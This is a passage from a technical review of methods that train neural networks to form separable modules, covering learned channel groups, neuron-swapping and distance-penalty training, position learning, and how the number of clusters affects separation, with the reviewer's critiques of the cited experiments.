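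Training has two phases. In the joint phase, stochastic gradient descent updates the weights and the group memberships together, starting from random or pretrained weights. The memberships approach 0 or 1, and the weights between groups shrink almost to zero. Each neuron then gets a hard label, and the diagonal blocks of each weight matrix become separate, smaller layers. In the fine-tuning phase, the network trains on only the task loss and weight decay. The labels can no longer change, because the weights between branches have been removed.

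### Accuracy and savings

For CIFAR-100, Hwang and colleagues used a wide residual network, which has many channels per layer. Splitting its six highest layers removed 32% of the weights and 15% of the computation, and accuracy rose by 0.3%. Splitting only the final classification layer saved little because most of the weights in this network are in its convolutional layers. Splits that reached further down or branched repeatedly saved more but lost a little accuracy.

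On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, the results depended on the starting network. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, has most of its weights in its top fully connected layers. Splitting these layers removed a large share of the weights but little of the computation, and accuracy fell slightly. In ResNet-18, a small residual network, accuracy fell further as more layers were split. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its layers, with at most 512 channels for 1,000 classes, were too narrow to divide.

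They then doubled the number of channels in ResNet-18 and split its six highest layers. This removed 38% of the weights and 12% of the computation, and accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on average. The savings are presumably relative to the widened network. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the split network would still have about two and a half times as many as the original ResNet-18. On this evidence, complete separation lowers accuracy unless the network has spare width. *SplitPlace* (2021), a study of how to spread networks over small devices, takes the more pessimistic view that splitting by class generally lowers accuracy, because the parts share little information.

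The learned groups followed the meaning of the classes, although SplitNet was given no information about how classes relate. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories of five classes each. With four groups and only the final layer split, all five classes in the people category (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) went into the same group. In every one of the 20 categories, at least three of the five classes ended up together. If each class had been assigned to a group at random, this would happen in a given category 41% of the time, and in all 20 about once in 45 million tries.

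### Baselines with groups chosen in advance

Hwang and colleagues also built three versions of the network whose groups were fixed before training. In the random version, they assigned classes to groups arbitrarily. The semantic version took its groups from the dataset's class taxonomy. For the clustering version, they trained the base network first and grouped its classes by hierarchical spectral clustering. In all three, they split the layers into equal branches and then trained the network from scratch.

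On CIFAR-100, groups from the taxonomy and groups from the clustering both beat random groups, and SplitNet beat all three. On ImageNet, SplitNet beat random groups in every experiment. SplitNet needs neither a taxonomy nor a previously trained network.

The three baselines train from random weights and have equally wide branches, so the symmetry argument applies to their hidden neurons, and the versions differ essentially only in which classes share a branch. Grouping related classes worked better than grouping classes at random.

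SplitNet's lead over the taxonomy and clustering versions is harder to interpret because SplitNet both learns its groups and starts from a fully connected network whose cross-group weights disappear gradually. Hwang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the gradual removal, which they think acts as a regularizer and so reduces overfitting. Better group assignments may explain only a fraction of the gap, or none of it.

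Two further experiments would separate the explanations. The first would train a new network from scratch, split from the start into the groups that SplitNet learned. If it matched SplitNet, the learned groups would explain SplitNet's result. The second would train a fully connected network under $R_W$ with fixed taxonomy labels and remove its cross-group weights at the same point in training as SplitNet does. If that network matched SplitNet, gradual removal would be enough, and learning the labels would only save someone the work of choosing them.

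### Channel groups in convolutional networks

Other work from 2017 to 2019 learned groups within single convolutional layers to make image classifiers small and fast enough for phones. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel depends on every input channel. Group convolution divides both into $k$ groups, and each group of output channels depends only on its own group of input channels. With equal groups, this cuts the weights and computation to $1/k$ and gives a weight matrix with blocks on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

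Learned channel groups developed from fixed ones. *Deep Roots* (2017) recounts that AlexNet's designers used groups only to split training between processors, and noticed that one group learned colour features and the other texture features, whatever the random starting weights. The grouped AlexNet had about 57% fewer weights than the same network without groups, and its top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses) was about one percentage point lower.

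Unlike in SplitNet, engineers using group convolution normally want information to cross between groups from one layer to the next, since otherwise the network would split into isolated branches. Many designs therefore shuffle the channels between layers. Every layer can then have $C = 1$ for its own labels while the network as a whole has no clusters. Results for group convolution therefore show how much complete separation within one matrix reduces performance, and they probably understate the loss from clusters that run through many layers.

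Nor do these methods cover language models. The conversions of trained transformers described earlier form their groups only after training.

### CondenseNet: fixed output groups that choose their inputs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CondenseNet*, studied DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They found that using fixed groups in the layers that combine these inputs drastically reduced accuracy. The input channels come from different depths and do different things, so a group of consecutive channels might contain only the outputs of early layers. Randomly shuffling the inputs before grouping them helped, but the grouped network was still less accurate than a smaller DenseNet with the same amount of computation.

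They therefore fix only the output side of the assignment, dividing the output channels into equal groups at random before training. They argue that this loses nothing because output channels have no inherent order, which is the same reasoning as the symmetry argument for hidden neurons. Training then determines which inputs each group needs.

The selection takes the first half of training. A penalty on the length of the vector of weights between each input and all of a group's outputs pushes the group to use few inputs. At the end of each stage, the method adds up the absolute weights from each input into each group and deletes the weakest connections. In the 300-epoch experiments on CIFAR, three stages each removed a quarter of the original weights, at epochs 50, 100 and 150. The last deletion removed half of the weights that were left, and the training loss jumped, then recovered. After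 epoch 150, the connections are frozen and only the remaining weights train.

Huang and colleagues also tried training normally for 300 epochs, deleting the weights in one step, and then fine-tuning for another 300 epochs. Deleting them gradually gave higher accuracy in half the training time, so choosing the inputs early and then training for a long period with frozen groups worked better than choosing them late from a fully trained network.

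These layers don't fully separate the groups, because two groups may select the same input and some inputs may go unused. Suppose four groups each select a quarter of the inputs independently at random, and all remaining weights are equal in size. About 26% of the inputs would then feed more than one group, and $C$ would be only 0.68 even if each input had the label of a group that uses it. Learned groups don't select inputs at random, so the actual value could be higher or lower. Software can still run the layer as an ordinary group convolution by copying the shared inputs, but the weight graph has links between clusters.

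### Fully learnable groups that never freeze

Wang, Kan and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Learnable Group Convolution for Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks*, made the groups of both input and output channels learnable. Each channel has a row of $k$ numbers, which softmax turns into probabilities of belonging to each of the $k$ groups. On each training batch, the method puts each channel in its most probable group and sets all weights between different groups to zero. The network computes with hard groups from the first step, whereas SplitNet keeps its memberships soft until it splits the network.

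Picking the most probable group has no useful gradient, so the method treats the hard labels as if they were the probabilities when it computes gradients. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight between input channel $i$ and output channel $j$ as the network uses it, zero if the two are in different groups, and $W_{ji}$ the stored value. Leaving out the factors from softmax, the push on channel $i$ toward group $u$ is

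$$-\sum_{j \in u} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}}\, W_{ji}$$

Each product estimates how much the loss would change if the connection were switched on. For example, if the stored weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, switching it on would lower the loss by about 0.1, so the channel moves toward that group. The push from SplitNet's $R_W$ instead depends on the sizes of the weights, not on whether they help with the task. The stored weights keep receiving updates while switched off, so a channel that changes groups uses weights that have continued to train.

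Group memberships can change on every batch until training ends, though changes become rarer in the ImageNet experiments as the learning rate falls to zero.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with fixed groups in the same networks. The table gives error rates, and the face test asks whether two photographs show the same person:

| Test | Network | Groups | Fixed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
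| ImageNet | CondenseNet | 4 | 29.0% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 2 | 6.04% | 5.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 4 | 6.64% | 5.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 8 | 7.51% | 6.91% |
| Matching faces | ResNet-50 | 2 | 1.19% | 1.18% |
| Matching faces | ResNet-50 | 4 | 1.22% | 1.18% |
| Matching faces | ResNet-50 | 8 | 1.70% | 1.27% |

Learned groups were more accurate than fixed groups in every comparison, but several of the differences are tiny. The face test has 6,000 pairs, so the difference is less than one pair with two groups and about 26 pairs with eight. On CIFAR-10 with two groups, the difference is 15 of 10,000 images. On faces, accuracy with fixed groups fell from 98.81% to 98.30% as the number of groups rose from two to eight, though Wang and colleagues write that accuracy "drops dramatically" with fixed groups.

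The ImageNet difference is large. CondenseNet's own method, with fixed outputs and chosen inputs, had an error of 26.2% with the same listed amount of computation, so choosing the inputs accounts for most of the gain over fixed groups. Huang and colleagues also tested a smaller CondenseNet with 274 million multiplications per image instead of 529 million, and its error was 29.0%. In this architecture, learned inputs therefore reached the accuracy of fixed groups with about half the computation. But fixed groups are known to be a poor choice for DenseNet-style layers like these, and the comparison doesn't include a sensible fixed assignment, such as giving every group an equal share of the channels from each earlier layer.

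The paper lists the same number of multiplications and weights for the fixed and learned versions of each network, but it is also unclear whether these counts were really equal. The method lets groups differ in size, and its loss has no term to balance them. As with unequal clusters under a penalty, a learned assignment could then be more accurate simply because it cuts fewer weights. Either the groups stayed nearly equal without a balance term, or the listed counts differ from the real ones.

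Some of the gain on MobileNetV2 may come from mixing information between groups. If the fixed version used the same consecutive blocks in successive layers without shuffling, little information would pass between blocks, whereas learned groups that differ from layer to layer would allow more mixing. Clusters that span several layers would lose this advantage.

### Learning how many groups each layer has

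Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Learning-to-Group Channels via Groupable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used very few extra parameters to let each layer learn its number of groups. Their method numbers a layer's channels from 0 in binary, so a layer with 1,024 channels needs ten digits. Each digit has a gate that is open or closed. An input and an output channel connect only if their numbers agree on every digit whose gate is closed.

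With eight channels and only the last gate closed, the even channels form one group and the odd channels another. Closing the first gate as well gives the four groups {0,2}, {1,3}, {4,6} and {5,7}. Each closed gate doubles the number of groups, which are always equal in size. A layer of 1,024 channels has ten gates, which allow only 1,024 patterns, a tiny fraction of the possible assignments. The method therefore learns how many groups to use but very little about which channels belong together.

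A real number controls each gate. It starts at a random value of $\pm 10^{-8}$, and the gate is open if the number is zero or more. As with Wang and colleagues' labels, the gradient passes through this hard step as if it were smooth. If the network exceeds a budget for the total number of connections, the loss increases slightly, by about 1.4% at twice the budget, which keeps the gates from all staying open. The gates can change throughout training, and ordinary group convolutions replace them afterward.

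The baseline was ResNeXt, an ImageNet classifier that uses 32 groups in every grouped layer. Learning the number of groups in each layer raised the 50-layer network's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.4%, with 0.83 times as much computation in the grouped layers. The 101-layer network's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 79.9%, with 0.70 times as much computation. Lower layers tended to learn fewer groups than higher ones, which is consistent with SplitNet's choice not to split the lower layers.

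Zhang and colleagues then ran the control that is missing for SplitNet. They put the learned group numbers into ordinary ResNeXt networks as fixed settings and trained these from the beginning. The columns give accuracy on ImageNet, and the smaller budget allows a third of the connections of the larger one:

| Network | Budget | Numbers learned in training | Same numbers, fixed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
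| 50 layers | Larger | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 50 layers | Smaller | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 101 layers | Larger | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 101 layers | Smaller | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Three runs of the learned 101-layer network with different random seeds scored 79.9%, 79.8% and 79.6%, so differences of 0.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Learning the numbers during training brought no further benefit once they were known.

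The symmetry argument predicts this result. In ResNeXt, each grouped layer sits directly between two layers that connect every input channel to every output channel, so the channels on both sides of the grouped layer are interchangeable and only the group sizes can matter. The inputs to a DenseNet layer differ from each other from the start, as do SplitNet's output classes, and in both cases the choice of group members changed accuracy. For a clusterability penalty on a network trained from scratch, this suggests learning which inputs and classes belong together, and how large the clusters should be, before working on the labels of hidden neurons.

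## Moving neurons during training: brain-inspired modular training

A penalty can also encourage modules without a list of groups. Each neuron gets a position in space, and the penalty is larger for long connections than for short ones, so placing neurons that work together near each other can lower it. A neuron's position therefore acts as its cluster label. The penalty resembles one with fixed labels if positions never change, and one with learned labels if neurons can swap positions.

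Liu, Gan and Tegmark (*Seeing is Believing*, 2023) call their version of this idea brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). They suggest that brains are modular because long nerve fibres take more energy, space and time. Ordinary training does not penalise long connections more than short ones, since the order of neurons in a layer has no meaning.

### Charging each weight by its length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark place each layer's neurons in an evenly spaced row and stack the rows a distance $y_*$ apart. Neuron $j$ in a layer of $n$ neurons has the horizontal position $x_j = j/n$, and the weight between neuron $j$ in one row and neuron $k$ in the next has the length

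$$d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

where $A$ sets the width of the rows. (Read literally, the paper's formulas multiply by $A$ twice, which is probably a slip.) The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum d_{jk}\,|W_{jk}|$$

with the sum running over all weights in the network, plus a similar charge of $y_*$ per unit of bias. Setting $A = 0$ gives an ordinary L1 penalty. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$, the values for their simplest tasks, a weight that runs straight down costs 0.1 per unit of size and one that crosses the whole row costs about 2.1.

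Unlike a penalty with fixed blocks, BIMT's penalty doesn't require choosing the number of clusters, and it rises gradually with distance instead of jumping at a block's edge. It therefore penalizes some connections inside a wide module. It also falls when all the weights shrink, unlike a penalty based on $C$, so BIMT makes a network sparser as well as more modular. Telling these two effects apart requires comparing BIMT with a plain L1 penalty.

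### How neurons trade places

Gradient descent alone can leave long connections in place. Suppose a useful neuron sits far from the neurons it connects to. To move its job closer, training would have to build a copy in a better position while the original fades, and the network would usually perform worse in between. Liu, Gan and Tegmark get around this by moving the neuron in one step:

1. Every 200 training steps, score each neuron by the total absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights.
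2. In each layer, take the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. (Here $k$ is not the number of clusters. They used 6 or 30.)
3. For each of these, calculate how the total charge would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
4. Make the trade that lowers the charge most, or none if no trade lowers it.

A neuron keeps its weights and bias when it moves, so the network's function stays the same.

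For example, in a network with four inputs, a hidden layer of four neurons and four outputs, with $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$, neighbouring positions are 0.5 apart. A weight that shifts by $s$ positions therefore has length $0.5s + 0.1$.

| Hidden neuron | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, from input 1 | 1, to output 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2, from input 4 | 1, to output 4 | 3.3 |
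| 3 | 1, from input 3 | 1, to output 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1, from input 2 | 1, to output 1 | 2.7 |

The total is 6.4. Neuron 2 has the highest score, 3, so with $k = 1$ only it can start a trade. Trading it with neuron 1 would raise the total to 8.9, trading with neuron 3 would lower it to 5.9, and trading with neuron 4 would lower it to 1.4, so the method trades neurons 2 and 4.

If positions 1 and 2 in every layer form one cluster and positions 3 and 4 form the other, then 4 of the 11 units of squared weight lie inside clusters before the trade, so $C = 0.36$ over both matrices. After the trade, $C = 1$, although no weight has changed in size, because the trade in effect relabels two neurons. The penalty also pulls less strongly on the weights of neuron 2. It pulls each weight toward zero with a strength proportional to the weight's length, and the length of both of this neuron's weights has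 dropped from 1.1 to 0.1.

Swapping neurons also keeps the groups balanced. The set of positions is fixed, so the neurons can't all move to the same place, which would be equivalent to putting them all in one cluster.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark give the complexity of one round as $O(nkL)$ for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, which counts the swaps considered. Checking one swap means summing the penalties on two neurons' weights, so the arithmetic grows roughly as $n^2 k L$. For a layer of 100 neurons and $k = 30$, a round considers about 3,000 swaps, while the layer has about $10^{158}$ possible orderings. The search can therefore miss the best ordering, and it never starts a swap from a neuron with small weights.

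Neurons in a transformer have fewer ways to trade places. A trade in the residual stream has to happen in every layer at once. Inside an attention layer, neurons can trade places only within the same attention head (one of several units that work in parallel), although whole heads can also be swapped. Liu, Gan and Tegmark also removed layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations, because it works against sparsity. They tested the method only on a two-layer transformer with a toy problem.

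### What the networks looked like

The networks became sparse enough to draw and read. In one task, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4 and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. BIMT split the network into two parallel parts, one for each output. In another task, three outputs needed overlapping sets of squared inputs. The network computed each square once and shared it among the outputs that needed it, so it didn't form separate clusters. BIMT has no target number of groups, so it can leave a network undivided when outputs need the same intermediate values.

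BIMT reduced performance a little on most tasks. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three small classification tasks and dropped from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST. On the formula-fitting tasks, BIMT multiplied the error by 1.3 to 11, though the error was small without it.

The modules were not always independent. On modular addition (the remainder of a sum after division by 59), the network formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to voting, in which the modules together correct errors that each would make alone. The modules are easy to see, but a researcher can't study one and ignore the rest.

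### With and without swaps

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested the method's parts on a small network with two hidden layers that had to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. They trained it with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 and the distance penalty, with L1 and swaps, and with all three. Only the full method gave a drawing with two clear parallel modules, and the version without swaps kept some long connections. When they removed the smallest weights, however, the full method and the version without swaps both did best, ahead of L1 alone. Swaps made the drawing clearer but did little to help the network solve the task with fewer weights.

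The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (December 2023) adds a quantitative comparison to the pictures. Its networks scored highest on Newman's modularity, the measure from which Golechha and colleagues derived $C$.

Of the five versions, L1 with swaps adds little information to L1 alone. When the loss doesn't penalise distance, a swap changes neither the network's function nor the L1 penalty, so training continues as it would have without the swap, apart from the order of the neurons. (There could be a small disturbance if the optimiser's running averages don't move with the neurons.) The swaps therefore make the drawing of the network tidier, and any other difference from L1 alone is mostly due to chance.

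That makes it possible to estimate the noise in an independent test. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one MNIST network with each of the five versions and searched automatically for the circuits that detect circles and straight lines. The search finds the neurons that matter by copying activations from one image's run into another's. The first two columns give the gap between the output scores of the circuit and the full network, so lower is better. The last two give the circuit's sparsity on a scale from 0 to 1.

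| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Sparsity, circles | Sparsity, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| L1, distance and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

The full method came first in every column. But adding swaps to plain L1, which should have no effect, changed the gap by 0.39 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Adding swaps to the distance penalty lowered the gap by 0.53 and 0.14, which is not clearly more than noise. Nainani's confidence intervals don't settle whether swaps help, because they come from resampling images rather than retraining networks. The distance penalty had a clearer effect on sparsity, cutting the share of the network left in the circuit from about 4.5% to 1.8%. Adding swaps cut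 it only slightly further, to about 1.5%.

Training with swaps also used almost 1.5 times as much memory and took much longer. Nainani traced the extra time to the swaps, not to calculating distances.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) shows the limits of swaps that only rearrange a network. It tested them on ordinary networks and on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. On a task made up of several separate parity problems, swaps revealed modules in both types. On a task with nested majority votes, swaps worked for the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, but the overall structure of the ordinary network was unclear with or without them.

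### Recurrent networks

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network, whose hidden neurons feed back into each other at every time step, in the follow-up paper *Growing Brains*. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks share subtasks, such as remembering a direction. All weights had an L1 penalty, and the weights between hidden neurons also had a penalty that increased with the distance between the neurons.

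The network ended up using about 100 neurons, mostly near the middle of the grid. Liu, Khona and colleagues sorted these neurons into functional groups by how much their activity varied on each task, then checked whether the neurons in each group were close together. They counted isolated neurons, which have no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and measured how widely each group was spread. They compared both measures with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons. The values for BIMT networks fell far outside the random range, while those for networks trained with L1 alone or no penalty fell inside it.

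The other two networks were bound to give this result, since nothing in their training connects a neuron's position with its function. The comparison shows that the full method places neurons with similar functions together, but not whether this requires swaps, because the paper doesn't test the distance penalty without them. The paper justifies swaps with a general argument that, without them, a network that already works but has long connections would mostly keep those connections.

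BIMT gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than L1 on the two-dimensional grid. When the hidden neurons stood in a single line, or when the network learned a harder set of 84 tasks, the trade-off was about the same as with L1. Grouping neurons by function therefore did little harm to performance but didn't reliably improve it.

### Switching distance and relocation on and off

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) give the most direct test of fixed against movable neuron positions. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train policies, the networks that choose the agent's next action. The agent moved around a small grid, either to reach one of two keys or to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The obstacle task also had a three-dimensional version. Each policy had two hidden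 layers of 32 neurons.

They replaced the absolute weight in the charge with a logarithm:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|W_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between two neurons, which lies between 1 and about 1.41 in the paper's layout, and $d_s = 0.95$. With $d_s$ subtracted, the factor multiplying the weight is 0.05 for a connection that runs straight down and 0.46 for the longest connections, a ratio of about nine instead of 1.4.

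The logarithm favours one large weight over several small ones. If $d_{ij} - d_s$ were 1, the penalty would be $2\log 2 = 1.39$ for two weights of size 1 and $\log 3 = 1.10$ for a single weight of size 2. The L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases. In their comparison, networks trained with the logarithm had better-separated modules than L1 networks that performed equally well.

Relocation works like the swaps in BIMT and applies to the ten highest-scoring neurons in each layer. The penalty rises from zero to full strength between 20% and 30% of the way through training, so the network learns the task first. After training, Soligo and colleagues removed the smallest weights and trained the rest a little longer without the penalty.

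They measured the modules in two ways, after finding them with an adapted version of the Louvain algorithm, which picks the number of groups itself. For one module, isolation is

$$I = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total absolute weight inside the module and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total weight that connects it to the rest. The isolation of a network is the average over its modules. This is close to n-cut, but n-cut counts each inside link twice, once for each end. In the 4-by-4 example from the first section, the clusters {1,3} and {2,4} have isolations of 0.75 and 0.80.

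The second measure, correlation alignment, tests whether neurons that connect strongly also behave alike. Soligo and colleagues recorded the activations, calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons and clustered the neurons on these correlations. They then compared the result with the clusters found from the weights, using the adjusted Rand index. Let $a$ be the number of neuron pairs that share a cluster in both groupings, $s$ and $f$ the numbers that share one in each grouping, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The index is

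$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - sf/N}{(s+f)/2 - sf/N}$$

The index equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The formula printed in the paper omits $N$ and would divide by zero for identical groupings, so it must contain an error. The index drops quickly even when groupings differ only slightly. For example, if one grouping splits eight neurons into 1–4 and 5–8 and the other into 1–3 and 4–8, only neuron 4 is out of place, but the index is 0.49.

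Soligo and colleagues then trained policies with distance weighting and relocation switched on and off separately. In the drawings, only the policies with both had cleanly separated modules. But drawings are biased towards relocation, because a network with perfectly separate modules can still look tangled if each module's neurons are scattered along the rows. Isolation and alignment don't depend on the order of the neurons, so they are better evidence.

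On those measures, the two ingredients had different effects:

| Measure, at equal return | Distance weighting | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Raised it, less so under strong penalties | Raised it, less so under strong penalties |
| Correlation alignment | Raised it, more so under strong penalties | No increase |
| Sparsity | Lowered it | Made up for the loss, mainly under strong penalties |

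This test has the strength of comparing networks with equal return (average reward), since a stronger penalty almost always gives cleaner modules but somewhat worse performance. The appendix shows the results as plots without a table, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

Relocation can affect training only through the distance-based penalty, for the same reason as in BIMT. It must therefore contribute to isolation by shortening important long connections, which lowers their penalty and lets the penalty remove other connections instead. Soligo and colleagues give much the same explanation but call for further analysis, and note that a weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance. They suggest that relocation matters less under strong penalties because the network is then so sparse that its paths separate anyway.

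Letting neurons move during training gave somewhat better separation than fixing their positions, but it didn't make the weight-based groups match the neurons' behaviour any better. The distance penalty improved that match even when the neurons stayed fixed.

At the strength where modules first appeared, the penalty lowered the policies' average return by 11.4% in the obstacle task, 12.5% in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the key task. The networks kept only 3.5% to 11% of their parameters. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the distance penalty rather than the relocation of neurons. Nainani found the opposite on MNIST, perhaps because of differences in layer width and software.

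### Inputs and outputs that sort themselves

Relocation also moved inputs and outputs, which have fixed meanings. In the three-dimensional obstacle task, training lined up the x-coordinates of objects above the actions that move the agent along the x-axis, and likewise for y and z, although the network had not been given this grouping. In the key task, the input that identifies the correct key stayed connected to both navigation modules even under strong penalties, because the agent needs it to decide how to move in either direction.

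Soligo and colleagues checked these roles by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it. In one three-dimensional policy, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a policy for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. Separation was weaker in a key-task policy trained with a milder penalty, where disabling one module reduced its moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced its moves by only 42%. A policy for the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis, formed a single module.

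On MNIST, Liu, Gan and Tegmark kept the pixels in place but let the ten output classes move, and the classes 1 and 7 became neighbours. They suggest this is because the digits look alike. The evidence is weak, since two given classes in a row of ten are neighbours by chance one time in five.

Much of the benefit of relocation may come from sorting the inputs and outputs. Labels for hidden neurons are arbitrary at the start of training, but a poor order of inputs and outputs forces long connections regardless of the hidden neurons. No published ablation moves only the inputs and outputs, or only the hidden neurons, so the two contributions have not been separated.

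### Learning positions by gradient descent

Swaps move neurons between fixed positions. Gradient descent could instead adjust the positions, but Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* that with only a distance penalty, all the neurons would probably drift to the centre. Every connection would then be short, and the penalty would no longer favour any grouping. Learned cluster labels collapse in the same way without a balance term.

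Mészáros and colleagues avoid it by making distance useful. Their networks consist of spiking neurons, which send brief pulses, and the distance between two neurons sets how long a pulse takes to arrive. The network classifies recordings of spoken digits, a task in which delays help it combine sounds from different moments. If $d_{ij}$ is the delay from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the gradient for the horizontal position of neuron $i$ is

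$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i - x_j}{d_{ij}} \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_{ij}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_{ji}} \right)$$

Each connection pushes its two neurons apart if a longer delay would lower the loss and pulls them together if a shorter one would. A network with 128 hidden neurons in a plane learns 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays, and it reached similar accuracy.

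A distance-weighted L1 penalty made the networks more modular, and modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty, whereas with ordinary L1 it peaked earlier. The distance-weighted penalty acted only on the weights, so only the task loss moved the neurons. The study has no baseline with fixed positions, so its results don't show whether learning the positions made the networks more modular. Mészáros and colleagues considered comparing against fixed random delays but left this out because it is unclear how to choose them.

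Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, did make that comparison. Their method, Learned Wiring (LeWi), gives each neuron three coordinates and connects two neurons in adjacent layers only if they are closer than a fixed radius $R$, with $R^2 = 1.5$. For a pair at distance $d$ inside the radius, the network uses the weight

$$\widetilde W = W \cdot \sigma(R^2 - d^2)$$

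where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. There is no charge for distance. If a stronger connection would lower the task loss, its two neurons move closer, and if a weaker one would, they move apart. Once they reach the radius, the connection switches off and gets no more gradient. It can return only if other connections bring the neurons back within range.

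The factor $\sigma(R^2 - d^2)$ varies only from 0.82 for neurons in the same place to 0.5 for neurons a distance $R$ apart, so the method mostly determines which connections exist. A version that switched connections on and off without this factor performed about as well. The share of active connections fell from 61% at the start to between 29% and 40% after training on targets built from functions of two variables.

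Zhou and colleagues found that freezing the positions at their random starting values made predictions worse on these targets, as did a fixed random choice of connections. They also compared complete methods. The table gives the average error over a range of training-set sizes, where lower is better. The last column is a method that calculates weights from neuron positions instead of learning them separately:

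| Target function | LeWi | BIMT | No penalty | Positions in place of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent pairs of inputs | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.233 |
| Tree of two-input functions | 0.508 | 0.592 | 0.633 | 0.861 |
| Two-input functions with shared parts | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.271 | 0.643 |
| One function of all eight inputs | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.404 |

BIMT beat the ordinary network on every target with separable parts, and LeWi beat both. On the last target, which has none, LeWi did worse than the ordinary network. The differences between LeWi and BIMT can't be attributed to how the neurons move, because BIMT also has a distance penalty and keeps every connection.

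The method in the last column comes from *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (2025). In the paper's tests, a network of this kind classified 90.2% of MNIST digits correctly, less than ordinary networks with as many parameters or as many hidden neurons. Positions seem to work better for deciding which weights should exist than for replacing the weights.

Zhou and colleagues measured prediction error and how well the learned connections matched the target's structure, but did not measure $C$ or n-cut. Their frozen-position test is good evidence that movable positions help a network learn from less data when the task has parts, but it does not show whether movable positions also leave less weight between the parts. The test by Soligo and colleagues remains the closest evidence on that question.

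## How the number of clusters changes the result

With $k$ fixed, equal blocks, a share $1/k$ of each layer's weights lies inside the blocks, and the clusterability loss pulls the rest toward zero. Of the 4,096 weights in a 64-by-64 layer, 2,048 lie inside blocks for $k = 2$, 1,024 for $k = 4$ and 512 for $k = 8$. A larger $k$ also lowers the chance level of $C$, so $C = 0.6$ is poor for two clusters but would be respectable for eight.

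The blocks for $k = 8$ fit inside the blocks for $k = 4$, which fit inside the two blocks for $k = 2$. A network with no cross-cluster weight at $k = 8$ therefore has none at $k = 4$ either. So the lowest task loss a fully separated network can reach stays the same or rises each time $k$ doubles. It is safer to choose $k$ too small than too large. Two independent parts can still form inside one block, though the penalty doesn't encourage it, but too large a $k$ splits up groups of neurons that need to be connected.

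### The sweep on Pythia-70m

Golechha and colleagues published one sweep over $k$ for networks trained with their penalty. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia-70m for two epochs at each of five values of $k$. To compare the results, one has to correct for chance:

$$C_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{C - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

This is 0 if the squared weight is spread evenly and 1 if the clusters are completely separate. The last column of the table, also calculated from $C$, gives the root-mean-square size of weights between clusters as a percentage of that of weights inside clusters.

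| $k$ | $C$ before | $C$ after | $C$ after, corrected | Cross-cluster weight relative to inside weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 0.954 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 9% |

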